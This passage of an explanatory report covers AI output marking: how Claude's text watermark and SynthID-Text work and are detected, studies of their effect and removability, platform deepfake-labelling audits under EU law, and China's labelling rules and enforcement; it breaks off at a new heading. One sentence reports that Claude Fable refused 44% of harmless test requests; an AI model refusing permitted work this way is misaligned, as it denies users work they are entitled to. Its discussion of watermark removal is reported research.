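The EU's marking duty became a public controversy less than two weeks after it took effect. In the second week of August 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed that every Claude model released from 2 August onward would watermark all the text it generates. Users cannot turn the watermark off. It applies worldwide because the company had no "durable way to scope it by region", according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). OpenAI took a narrower approach in October, letting developers opt in and planning to mark ChatGPT text only in the EU, as Rijo reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026).

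Dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting. One of them, Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, feared the mark would stay in his own writing even if Claude had only translated it or corrected the spelling. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no rise in cancellations. Within a week, a tool that claimed to remove the mark collected more than 10,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday noted in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) that nobody had published evidence that the tool worked.

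Users complained that the mark would spoil code and secretly identify them. Some called it useless because anyone could remove it, and others called it inescapable. Anthropic replied that the mark has no practical effect on quality, adds no hidden characters, costs nothing extra and carries no identifying information. Google had used the same method, SynthID-Text, in its Gemini models since 2024 and attracted far less attention.

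### How the mark gets into the text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it estimates how likely each possible next token is and draws one at random. Anthropic's example is a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where "overcast" and "grey" would do about equally well. Normally the choice between them depends on a random number. With the watermark, it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words, but still looks random to anyone without the key.

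SynthID-Text chooses the next token through a tournament. In a simplified version with one round, the model draws two candidates using its usual probabilities. A formula then uses the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself to give each candidate a 1 or a 0, like a coin flip. A candidate with a 1 is "favoured" and beats one with a 0, and ties are broken at random. The values change with the preceding words, so "grey" may win in one sentence and "overcast" in the next.

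The signal is stronger when the model had more choice. C is the probability that both draws produce the same token. When they do, the key cannot affect the choice, and the token is a favoured one half the time. When the draws differ, at least one of them is favoured three times in four. The chosen token is therefore favoured with probability ½ + (1 − C)/4, a result that Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) take from the SynthID-Text analysis in *Watermarking*. For two equally likely words, C is ½ and the probability is 62.5%. If one word has a 95% probability and the only alternative has 5%, it drops to about 52.4%. After "2 + 2 =" it is practically 50%, the same as in human writing.

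Code and short factual answers carry little watermark signal. Much of a program has to be exact, because a wrong choice would break it.

### Scoring a passage

A detector with the key recomputes the 1s and 0s for a text and counts the favoured tokens. In a text written without the key, about half the tokens would be favoured by chance.

Suppose 130 of a passage's 200 tokens are favoured. Chance alone would produce about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½) = √50, or about 7.1. The score is the number of standard deviations above chance, z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2. On the usual bell-curve approximation, about 1 human text in 90,000 would score this high.

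For a teacher with 30 essays, that risk is negligible. A platform that scanned ten million human-written texts would wrongly flag about 110. If it lowered the threshold to 117 favoured tokens out of 200 to catch more AI text, it would wrongly flag about 1%, or 100,000 texts. OpenAI gave this problem of scale as one reason for withholding an earlier text watermark in 2024.

The length of the text matters as much as the proportion of favoured tokens. Thirteen favoured tokens out of 20 is also 65%, but at least that many appear by chance about one time in eight.

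The calculation treats every token as an independent, fair coin flip. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how far real detectors depart from this assumption in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* One problem is that a company draws one key and uses it on everything. In their illustration, nine keys out of ten never flag a human text, while the tenth flags 10% of them. The average is 1%, but a company that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag human texts at ten times the advertised rate. Some real keys flag too many human texts because they happen to favour common phrases.

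SynthID-Text suffers less from unlucky keys because its formula uses the four preceding tokens, and any sequence of four tokens recurs less often than a common word. But its more sensitive detector has a worse problem, which is that no formula gives its error rate, so the operator has to set the threshold on a sample of unmarked text. Dao and colleagues did this with web pages, aiming for 1% false alarms. The detector worked well on other pages from the same collection, but it flagged, on average, more than a third of unmarked Python code. They suspect that Google and Anthropic use a detector of this type but could not confirm it. If the companies do, and have not calibrated it on code, it could flag code by a programmer who never used Claude.

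### The September tests on prose and code

Nobody outside Anthropic can compare Claude's answers with the watermark on and off, so Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 questions, they generated a watermarked answer, an unwatermarked answer from the same random starting point, and a second unwatermarked answer from a different starting point. The second unwatermarked answer showed how much answers vary by chance alone.

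The watermark affected prose no more than chance did. Perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for another language model to predict, changed by 0.3% on both models, while changing only the random starting point moved Llama's by 1.5%. An AI judge that did not know which answer was marked rated most pairs as ties, and its preference rates for the marked answers were 50.1% and 51.5%. Human readers might notice things that an AI judge misses, though Google also found no difference in users' ratings when it marked a share of live Gemini answers.

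The models also wrote ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems. Gemma's watermarked programs passed their tests slightly more often than its unwatermarked ones, 61.8% against 61.4%. Llama's watermarked programs passed less often, 60.7% against 63.8%, and the gap probably isn't due to chance. The users who predicted ruined code were mostly wrong, but three more failures in every hundred programs would still matter to paying users. It is not known whether Claude's watermark has a similar effect. Anthropic reports that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, and it doesn't apply the watermark where code has to be exact.

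Detection was weaker than the public debate assumed. With false alarms held to 1%, a simple detector that averages the scores caught 39% of watermarked prose passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. Better detectors exist. Rijo reports that OpenAI puts the detection rate for its own, different watermark at about 80% for 200 tokens, falling to 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. Anthropic acknowledges that a full rewrite completely removes this kind of watermark.

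On code, the detector did little better than guessing. It would score a marked program above an unmarked one only 55% to 57% of the time. Between a quarter and a third of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues see this as more of a problem for the provider, which has a legal duty to make its output detectable, than for the user. But the European Commission's guidelines exempt computer code from marking, so weak detection matters more legally for short prose. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to watermark free-form text only above 200 tokens, about the length at which the simple detector still missed three passages in five.

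### Which claims an outsider can check

Nemecek and colleagues sorted the August claims by what it would take to settle them. They mainly distinguished the published method, which anyone can test, from the version inside Claude, which only Anthropic can see.

| Claim | Who can check it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: no hidden characters or extra tokens | Anyone, on Claude itself | Outside inspection supports it |
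| Users: the mark lowers quality; Anthropic: it has no practical effect | Anyone, on open models; on Claude, only with Anthropic's help | No measurable effect on prose; up to three points on code |
| Users: the mark is easy to remove, or impossible to remove | Anyone, on open models; on Claude, only with Anthropic's help | Light editing usually leaves it; a full rewrite removes it |
| Anthropic: human writing that Claude edited can carry the mark | Outsiders with access to the detector | Nobody has published how often this happens |
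| Users: the mark can identify them; Anthropic: it cannot | An independent auditor with access to the keys | The published method encodes nothing about the user |

The method's record supports most of what Anthropic promised, but it can't show that Claude uses the method in the same way, at the same strength, or with the same keys.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key. The test asked Claude thousands of times to finish a sentence with one of four words, such as the names of fruits, and checked whether the digits just before the word affected the choice, as they would with a keyed watermark. Ten early versions found no such effect in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked. A redesigned version found a large effect in Fable and none in two Claude models that were not watermarked at the time. After Anthropic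 watermarked one of those two, Sonnet 5, the same questions produced nearly the same pattern as in Fable.

That is fairly good evidence that the pattern is the watermark. But the other newly marked model, Haiku 4.5, still showed nothing, and an unmarked model from another company produced a shift as large as Fable's. Fable also refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the digits, which broke a condition Desyatirikov had set in advance. The formal verdict was therefore "inconclusive".

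### Whether the mark can identify a user

American users probably have no constitutional objection to the mark, because *Talley*, *McIntyre* and the cases that followed restrain American governments, and here a private company is complying with a European law. The practical question is whether the mark could expose someone who writes anonymously with Claude's help.

The published method could not identify an individual user. Its detector measures how well a passage fits a key, and if every customer shares that key, a match shows only that some Claude user was involved. Anthropic states that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat.

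That assurance depends on how the company assigns its keys. As Nemecek and colleagues explain, a company that gave each customer a separate key could trace a text by trying the keys one after another, without adding anything to the text. It would not need much text. Anthropic had 300,000 business customers in September 2025. If each had its own key, and a 200-token passage had 130 favoured tokens under the right key, about three wrong keys would score equally well by chance. At 400 tokens and the same 65%, the odds against any one wrong key scoring that well would be roughly a billion to one, so the right customer would almost certainly be the only match. Four hundred tokens is around 300 English words, the length of a political leaflet.

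Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic does this. Other watermarking schemes can carry a short message such as an account number, so leaving user information out of a mark is a choice that a company could reverse or a government could order it to reverse. Separate keys would also add less to a company's power than they first seem to, because a provider that keeps its users' chats could search them for a passage without any watermark. The keys would matter most once the provider had deleted the chats.

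Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no outside test can tell shared keys from separate ones. This may be slightly too pessimistic. If Desyatirikov's pattern is the watermark, Anthropic cannot be using a fresh key for every request, though it could be rotating a few. Two customers who ran the same test and got the same pattern would have some reason to think they shared a key, but they would learn nothing about other customers' keys.

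### People whose own writing carries the mark

A match shows that Claude was probably involved in a text, but Anthropic concedes that it cannot tell "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), the company's first announcement alarmed people like Villarroya because it warned that text could trigger the mark even if Claude had only proofread, formatted or translated it. The company's 14 August explainer was more reassuring about proofreading, since nearly all the words remain the writer's.

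On these simplified numbers, the reassurance seems sound for light corrections. In a 1,000-token essay where Claude's own choices are favoured 65% of the time, 30 tokens chosen by Claude would raise the expected count of favoured tokens from 500 to 504.5, too small a change to distinguish from chance. If Claude chose 400 tokens, the expected count would be 560 and z would be about 3.8, enough for most detectors to flag the essay. If it translated the whole essay, the expected count would be 650 and z would be about 9.5.

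A researcher who writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it into English gets as strong a mark as someone who asked Claude to invent the paper, while an equally honest native speaker with the same ideas gets none. The Commission's guidelines treat translation as routine editing that needs no marking, so this burden comes from how Anthropic's system works and goes beyond what the law requires. In 2024, OpenAI cited the effect on non-native speakers as another reason for holding back its own watermark.

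Some AI detectors wrongly flag essays by non-native speakers because they rely on style and treat plain vocabulary as a sign of machine writing. A watermark detector checks for a pattern made with a key, so it should be less likely to wrongly flag someone who wrote the English unaided. Its accuracy may still vary between languages, and no company has published figures by language for a deployed system.

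Whether the watermark harms people depends on what schools, employers and clients do with a match. A university that allows translation tools but bans AI authorship could not tell from a match which of the two a student had used. A student who disputed the result would have to rely on a detector that Anthropic builds, calibrates and controls. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* promises to help users and outsiders detect the marks but leaves the details to later documentation.

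### Proposals for independent checks

Nemecek and colleagues propose five remedies, two of which need only the company's consent. The company could release matched outputs with and without the watermark, along with a detector that reports a score and not just a verdict. It could also publish its settings, including whether it turns the watermark off for predictable text such as code. Neither step would reveal the key. The other three remedies are accredited auditors who can inspect how a company manages its keys, an agreed test protocol, and a common way to query every provider's detector. Only the audit would show whether the watermark can identify users, and no accredited body exists to carry it out.

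Delbianco and colleagues propose that detectors report "watermark supported", "not supported" or "inconclusive", with separate limits on false accusations and missed watermarks. Before launch, a provider would obtain a certificate stating which text lengths, languages and kinds of editing its detector could handle. It would also sign each report and recalibrate the detector as texts changed. In their simulation, a passage of around 200 tokens was often too short for a firm answer after ordinary editing. The error limits hold only if the texts people submit resemble the calibration sample, an assumption that failed when Dao and colleagues moved from web pages to code.

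Dao and colleagues prefer a much stricter threshold. To hold false alarms to 1%, a detector would flag a text only if its nominal chance of error were at most 0.0025%. Under this rule, no key in their tests produced far more false alarms than intended, and most schemes still caught over 90% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens, though detection fell more for shorter passages. But the rule works only for detectors whose error rate follows from a formula, so it does not work for the calibrated SynthID detector that Anthropic may be using.

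Access to text detectors is also contested. The EU's code of practice allows companies to restrict them to verified experts while the results remain unreliable. OpenAI, which calls text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations" in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, has started with researchers. Restricting access protects people from careless accusations by amateurs, but it also leaves an accused writer unable to run the test. A single watermark shared by all providers would make checking simpler. *ByteMark* (2026) proposes one, but advises treating a match as evidence, not proof, and warns that the loss of the shared key would expose every participant's watermark at once.

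## AI labels on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube

A marking helps viewers only if software reads it and shows them a label, and on social media that software belongs to the platform. Google can watermark every picture Gemini makes, but someone scrolling past one on TikTok learns nothing from the watermark unless TikTok checks for it and displays the result. The platform also decides how visible the label is and whether the marking stays in the file when someone downloads it. The EU's AI Act lets private individuals post deepfakes without a label, so the platform is often the only party left that could add one.

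### What the Digital Services Act expects

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, places its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. These platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to elections or public health, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. Article 35(1) lists eleven possible measures. The last, point (k), is to prominently mark realistic fakes and give users an easy way to flag them.

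The official text from the Council of the European Union (2022) introduces the list with "Such measures may include, where applicable", so a platform that never labelled a deepfake would not automatically break the law. The European Commission would have to show that the platform had left a serious risk unaddressed, and the platform could answer that it removes or demotes harmful fakes instead.

The Commission expects more than the text requires. Its 2024 election guidelines recommend that large platforms label deepfakes clearly and keep the labels on when users reshare them, as Rijsbosch and colleagues explain. On 10 November 2026 the Commission opened a consultation on updating those guidelines, partly because of generative AI, according to its notice *Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*. The Commission does not appear to have fined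 any platform over missing AI labels.

Unlike the AI Act, point (k) covers manipulated content whatever tool made it, so it would include video-game footage passed off as a real air strike. Neither the DSA nor its public guidance specifies what labels should look like, how platforms should detect fakes, or what they should do about wrong labels.

### How platforms look for AI content

Platforms can most easily recognise AI content from their own tools, such as a video made with TikTok's effects. For other content, they can read signals that the maker of the AI tool put in the file. If the file has no such signals, they need a classifier, a model that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it.

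A platform can read another company's signal only if both use the same format. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, reported that in March 2026 Instagram recognised some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. Meta AI recorded the images' origin in a metadata field that IPTC defines. Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA metadata, although it sits on the steering committee of the group behind that standard. A platform that looks only for C2PA metadata won't detect Meta's signal.

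Rijsbosch and colleagues recorded what the four platforms said about their methods in August 2026 and tested them the following month.

| Platform | Must creators label realistic AI content? | Detection methods it names | Test uploads labelled | Labels visible without a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Video and audio, but not images | Meta's own tools; industry signals | 14 of 17 | 60% |
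| TikTok | Yes | Its own AI effects; C2PA | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | No | None | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | Yes | Its own tools; C2PA; an internal system | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The last column comes from a larger collection of posts, not from the test uploads.

### Seventeen test files

On 21 September the researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools made only one of the two, which left 17 files. They posted all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and only the eight videos to YouTube, using an empty account on each platform. When they checked 24 hours later, 36 of the 59 uploads had a label.

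Gemini was the only tool whose files were labelled on all four platforms. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of the OpenAI files, although the files carried C2PA metadata, which both platforms say they read. X labelled files from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway, but not from the other tools.

Missing signals explain little of this. Fifteen of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. They accounted for 52 of the 59 uploads, and the platforms labelled 34 of those 52, or 65%. The other two files, an image and a video from Luma, had only a visible watermark, yet Instagram labelled the image and YouTube labelled the video, presumably with the help of classifiers.

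The conditions were easy because the files were fresh and nobody had tried to hide where they came from. The test was also small, using one account on one day.

### What gets lost after upload

Apart from watermarks, most of the test files' original signals did not survive uploading. Metadata is easily lost because a platform that compresses an upload writes a new file, often without copying the metadata.

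Suppose someone makes a video with Gemini and posts it on Instagram, which labels it. A viewer downloads the video and posts it on TikTok. The C2PA metadata is probably gone by then, and TikTok does not list Google's watermark among the signals it reads. The copy may therefore appear without a label, even though it still contains the watermark that proves its origin.

Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently wrote a signal about its AI label into downloaded files. YouTube did so for some files, and Instagram and X mostly did not. A platform could comply with California's coming ban on knowingly stripping provenance data by preserving the original metadata when it compresses a file.

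### The deepfakes that people see

The upload test shows how platforms treat files of known origin. To find out what users see, Rijsbosch and colleagues used new accounts to search the four platforms for 20 keywords at the end of August. Fifteen were subjects on which a fake could do harm, including "war", "police", "migrants" and "trump", and the other five were about AI itself, including "deepfake" and "madewithai". After removing duplicates and other unsuitable posts, they had 10,722 left.

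Nobody knows how many of those posts were AI-made, so the researchers drew a random sample of 500, with 125 from each platform. Three of them judged the posts by eye, with at least two assessing each post independently. They classed 177 posts as wholly or partly generated or manipulated, and 75 of these as deepfakes.

Of the 75 deepfakes, 43 came from the 400 posts on risky subjects. Only 14 of the 43 carried a label, which is the 33% that the researchers emphasise. Even this figure overstates how well the platforms detect AI content, because it includes labels that creators added themselves with the platform's tool. The researchers found other AI content through AI keywords, which already give viewers some warning. That content carried labels much more often, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption are already willing to disclose.

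The 59 deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views and a mean of 8 million, so a few had very large audiences. These figures include labelled deepfakes. They come from posts that the platforms' search and recommendation systems displayed, so a typical deepfake probably reaches far fewer people.

The serious fakes included fabricated war footage, many invented scenes with politicians, and AI-made segments hidden in longer compilation videos. Two to four weeks later, only four of the deepfakes had disappeared, and two of those had carried a label, so platforms did not appear to be removing many of them instead of labelling them. This is weak evidence about removal in general, because the researchers couldn't see anything that platforms had removed before the search.

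### How far to trust the 33%

Even if these 43 deepfakes were a random sample of such posts, the sample is so small that the true labelling rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. They were not a random sample, because the keywords determined which posts the researchers saw.

The judgements are also uncertain. Two people assessed about 450 of the posts and agreed 84% of the time on whether a post was a deepfake. Their kappa score, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.68. It was lower for some of the legal criteria, such as whether the content looked like a genuine recording (0.55). The researchers settled disagreements by discussion, but the agreed answers could still be wrong.

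Two of their rules push the deepfake count in opposite directions. They counted content as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, which leaves out the best fakes. But they classed AI-made content as a deepfake if it would deceive a viewer with little digital experience who watched it once, and in doubtful cases they assumed it would.

Five posts that the researchers had classified as unclear or genuine carried an AI label. Either the platforms had information that the experts lacked, or they had labelled real content. The 33% labelling rate therefore applies to fakes that experts can spot by eye. The rate for better fakes could be higher if people make them with mainstream tools and leave the markings in, or lower if they remove them.

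### Why the earlier audits don't form a trend

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, published two earlier audits. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of TikTok's results contained AI imagery, and roughly half of those carried a label or some other disclosure. Instagram's results included only 13 AI posts, three of them labelled.

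AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts* studied TikTok accounts that post AI videos in bulk, often with automated tools. It examined about 25,000 posts from August and September 2025 and found no disclosure on 55% of them. According to AI Forensics' project summary, *Prompt, Upload, Repeat*, 354 such accounts drew 4.5 billion views.

In October 2025 the news site Indicator tested platforms by publishing 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and 169 (33%) got the correct label. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 (14%).

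Compared with the September figure of 82%, that would be an almost sixfold improvement for Instagram in six months. Part of the improvement may be real, but the two tests used different tools and different numbers of files, and Indicator found that even the upload device affected the result. The study by Rijsbosch and colleagues produced both 61% and 33% within a few weeks, which shows how much the method matters.

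The searches are also hard to compare. Stanusch and colleagues counted all AI imagery, including clips of Donald Trump as a toddler, and accepted an "#ai" hashtag on TikTok as a disclosure. Rijsbosch and colleagues counted only realistic fakes for their 33% figure and ignored captions. The difference between "half" on TikTok in 2025 and 33% across four platforms in 2026 therefore does not show that labelling got worse.

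Indicator's two audits are the best evidence of a trend, because the same site tested the same five platforms both times. Every platform except Instagram labelled a larger share of posts in the second audit. Among the posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, newer ones were also more likely to carry labels. YouTube's share jumped for posts from July onwards, soon after it introduced its internal detection system in May. But the number of AI posts probably rose too, which would have produced more labels even if detection had stayed the same.

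### Who adds the label

In 2025 nearly all the labels came from creators. Stanusch and colleagues found only one TikTok video that the platform had labelled. In the later TikTok study, creators used the label tool on 30% of posts and mentioned AI in the description on another 12%, while TikTok labelled 1.4%. In the posts Rijsbosch and colleagues collected in August 2026, creators had added only 37% of the labels on TikTok and 42% on Instagram. The samples differ, but the gap is so large that platforms have almost certainly taken over much of the labelling. X and YouTube don't release enough information to show who adds their labels.

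Creators have reason not to label AI content, since a label could lower engagement and several platforms have started to penalise mass-produced AI content. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*, Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August 2026, and YouTube closed 16 channels with 35 million subscribers in January. A creator could reasonably fear that platforms will use a label as evidence against them.

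The TikTok evidence suggests that creators left out labels more from carelessness than to hide their use of AI. AI Forensics found that only 10% of the accounts labelled consistently, about 30% never did, and the rest did so occasionally. Most of those that disclosed AI in the description did so near the start, where viewers could see it. AI Forensics found no link between a label and a video's reach, although some creators removed their AI hashtags for a day, perhaps to test this. TikTok did little to enforce its rule, so creators who forgot to label faced no penalty.

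### Wrong labels on real pictures

Platforms that rely on creators to disclose AI use will miss many fakes, and detection software will sometimes label real work. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta had put a "Made with AI" label on genuine photographs that they had only retouched. Meta renamed the label "AI info" and later moved it into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited. This made wrong labels less damaging, but it also made accurate labels harder to find and therefore less useful.

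A larger share of a classifier's labels are wrong when deepfakes are rare. At the rate Rijsbosch and colleagues found, about 110 of 1,000 posts on risky subjects would be deepfakes. A classifier that catches 90% of deepfakes and wrongly flags 2% of other posts (both figures are invented) would add 99 correct labels and 18 wrong ones to those posts. In a feed with only 10 deepfakes per 1,000 posts, it would add 9 correct labels and 20 wrong ones.

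A wrong label could seriously harm someone who has filmed a real atrocity, because it gives the people responsible an official-looking reason to call the footage fake. Indicator lists the dismissal of real images as synthetic among the problems surrounding labelling.

YouTube tries to limit the damage from mistaken labels by letting creators remove those its internal system applied, but not those based on firmer evidence, such as embedded signals. This division is sensible, but someone who has stripped the signals from a deepfake can remove its label as easily as an honest photographer can remove a mistaken one.

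### What a platform duty costs an anonymous poster

A duty on platforms, like one on providers, threatens anonymity much less than a duty on posters. Posters wrongly suspected of using AI would have their posts labeled but would not be investigated. An authority can check a platform without identifying any user by uploading test files from an empty account, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did.

A rule against stripping metadata could still expose people who post anonymously, such as a witness at a protest, because photographs often contain metadata about the time, the place and the camera. The rule therefore needs to exempt personal data, as California's does. Platforms could also replace the original metadata with a marker showing only that AI was involved.

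Wrong labels can be hard to dispute without exposing the poster, because the best proof that a photograph is genuine is often the original camera file, which may reveal where the photographer was standing. YouTube avoids this problem by letting creators remove a classifier's label themselves. On a platform without that option, an anonymous photographer might have to either hand over the file or leave the label in place.

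EU law may not help users much when a platform wrongly labels their posts. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to consider fundamental rights when they choose their measures, and it gives users an explanation and a way to complain when a platform removes or demotes their posts. A label alone doesn't remove or demote a post, so it isn't clear that the rights to an explanation and a complaint apply. The EU's public database of moderation decisions has no filter for labelling decisions, so outsiders can't count how many labels platforms apply or how many are wrong.

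## China's compulsory labels

Since 1 September 2025, China has required platforms to look for AI-made content, sort it by strength of evidence and put a visible notice beside it. The EU leaves these steps largely to platforms' judgement. The Chinese central government set the requirement in its *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which also apply to the companies that make AI tools, the app stores that offer them and the people who post AI-made content. In *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab, Qian (2026) compares the system with the EU's rules and US companies' voluntary C2PA commitments, and judges it possibly the most comprehensive of the three on paper.

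Before the Measures, rules in force since January 2020 already required prominent labels on fake audio and video, and rules from January 2023 introduced the current combination of a visible label and a hidden marking. The Measures extended these duties to every party in the chain from AI company to user, and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, now specifies the labels' dimensions.

### Who has to do what

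Providers must record in the metadata of every file their systems generate that the content is AI-made, along with the provider's name and a reference number for the item. They must add a visible label only where the content might confuse the public, but that condition covers more than it seems to. The standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, lists typical services that need labels, including chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping, music generators, text-to-image tools and any other service that generates content or significantly alters it.

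China requires the text of a label on a picture or video to be at least 5% as high as the shorter side of the frame, which is 54 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 video. A video's label must appear from the opening frame and stay for at least two seconds. An audio clip can carry a spoken notice or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". An inspector can check a label's size and duration by measuring them, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act requires only that markings be "prominent".

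The standard is weaker on hidden markings, because only metadata is compulsory, and a screenshot removes it. The Measures encourage watermarks and the standard permits them. The EU's voluntary code calls for both metadata and watermarks.

App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check their labelling materials before listing it. Users must declare AI-made content when they post it and label it with the platform's own tool. Private individuals are not exempt, so the Maastricht resident who could post her own AI-made flood picture without a label under EU law would have to declare it in China. The Measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide a label or marking, or to supply tools for doing so. They set no penalties of their own and leave regulators to apply existing laws.

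### Confirmed, declared and suspected

A platform must check each upload's metadata for a marking. If it finds none, it relies on the user's declaration or, if the user has made none, on its own detection.

| What the platform has | What its notice tells viewers | Code it writes into the file |
|---|---|---|
| A marking in the metadata | The content is AI-made | 1 |
| No marking, but the user declares AI | The content may be AI-made | 2 |
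| Neither, but a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-made | 3 |

If a woman makes a picture with a Chinese image generator and posts the original file, the platform reads the marking in the file and tells viewers that AI made the picture. A screenshot of the picture doesn't contain the marking. If she posts one and declares that the picture is AI-made, the platform tells viewers only that it may be, because it cannot verify her declaration. If she declares nothing, viewers see a notice only if the platform's software flags the picture as AI-made.

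Article 9 lets users ask a provider for output without a visible label, which a designer might want for a poster. The provider may agree after informing the user, in its terms, of the duty to label, and it must keep logs for at least six months. The file still carries an invisible marking, and the user must still declare that the picture is AI-generated when posting it.

Companies use this exception to offer unlabelled files as a product feature. Qian found that Dreamina, an image and video generator owned by ByteDance (the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin), puts watermarks on free users' files but not on premium users' files. Another ByteDance service explains the legal duties to users when it directs them to the unlabelled option. ByteDance's overseas video generator, Seedance 2.0, adds no visible watermark by default, and people in China can reach it through a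 VPN, a tool that gets around national internet blocks.

### Penalties since February 2026

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, announces most of its enforcement as campaign totals. Few of them concern labels alone.

| Announced in 2026 | Action | Offences covered |
|---|---|---|
| February | 13,421 accounts penalised; 543,000 items removed | Missing labels, fabricated stories, impersonation |
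| April | CapCut, Catbox and Dreamina ordered to correct their labelling | Labelling failures |
| July | AI campaign, phase one: 14,000 AI products and 26,000 accounts penalised; 6 million items removed | AI misuse in general |
| July | Short-video campaign: 241,000 videos removed; 21,000 accounts penalised; 1.275 million labels added or corrected | Missing tags of every kind, including those for staged drama |
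| September | AI campaign, phase two: 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps penalised; 5.61 million items removed | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
| September | One mini-program taken offline | Missing labels and markings; no security assessment |
| November | 3,961 accounts penalised; 47,000 items removed | AI impersonation of public figures |

The February total came from a campaign against unlabelled AI content, but TechNode reported that the violations also included maliciously invented events. A label might not have protected those posts, because Chinese law punishes false rumours whatever tool produced them.

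The April case is the clearest test of the labelling rules. Inspectors found that ByteDance's video editor CapCut, its character-chat app Catbox (Maoxiang in Chinese) and Dreamina did not label AI content effectively. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reports that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to fix the problems, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible. Neither that article nor Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) mentions a fine.

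A small company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, an app that works inside the messaging service WeChat, for AI chat and image generation. Neither its output nor its exported files had visible labels, and the metadata lacked the required marking, according to *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026). The regulator had the mini-program taken offline. The company had also skipped a compulsory security assessment, so the case does not establish that missing labels alone would get a product taken offline.

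The short-video total has little to do with AI. In May the CAC told video platforms to make every uploader choose one of six tags: fictional performance, AI-generated content, marketing, repost, personal opinion, or "no label needed". When state television tested 12 platforms, ten had the tags, while JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao still let people publish without choosing one (CCTV News, *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, 2026). Since 14 June, platforms have had to refuse AI videos that lack the proper label. In a commentary on a state news site, Zhang welcomes this as a move from punishing offenders afterwards to blocking them in advance (*AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, 2026).

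The accounts the regulator named in July had passed off staged scenes as real life, such as a single father delivering takeaways with his child, according to Science and Technology Daily's *短视频内容标注不规范？中央网信办从严处置* (2026). None of the examples involved AI. The same announcement suggests that platforms usually fix labels rather than remove videos, since they added or corrected about five labels for every video they removed.

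Summaries in English often leave out these distinctions. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry headed *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), with a software-written summary that doesn't break down the offences. If the mix of offences resembles that in the February total, many of the accounts also did something worse than omit a label.

Courts and police have punished individuals too. In March a Beijing court ordered a user who had posted AI videos about a dead livestreaming host to apologise and pay compensation. The videos falsely claimed that the host had depended on pills and alcohol and had to stream for 15 hours a day, and the user had neither labelled them nor cited sources (China Daily, *Court holds users liable for generated content online*, 2026). A correct label would probably have helped the defendant very little, because the host's agency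 had sued over its reputation and the judge said that users must check whether AI content is true before publishing it.

### How much gets through

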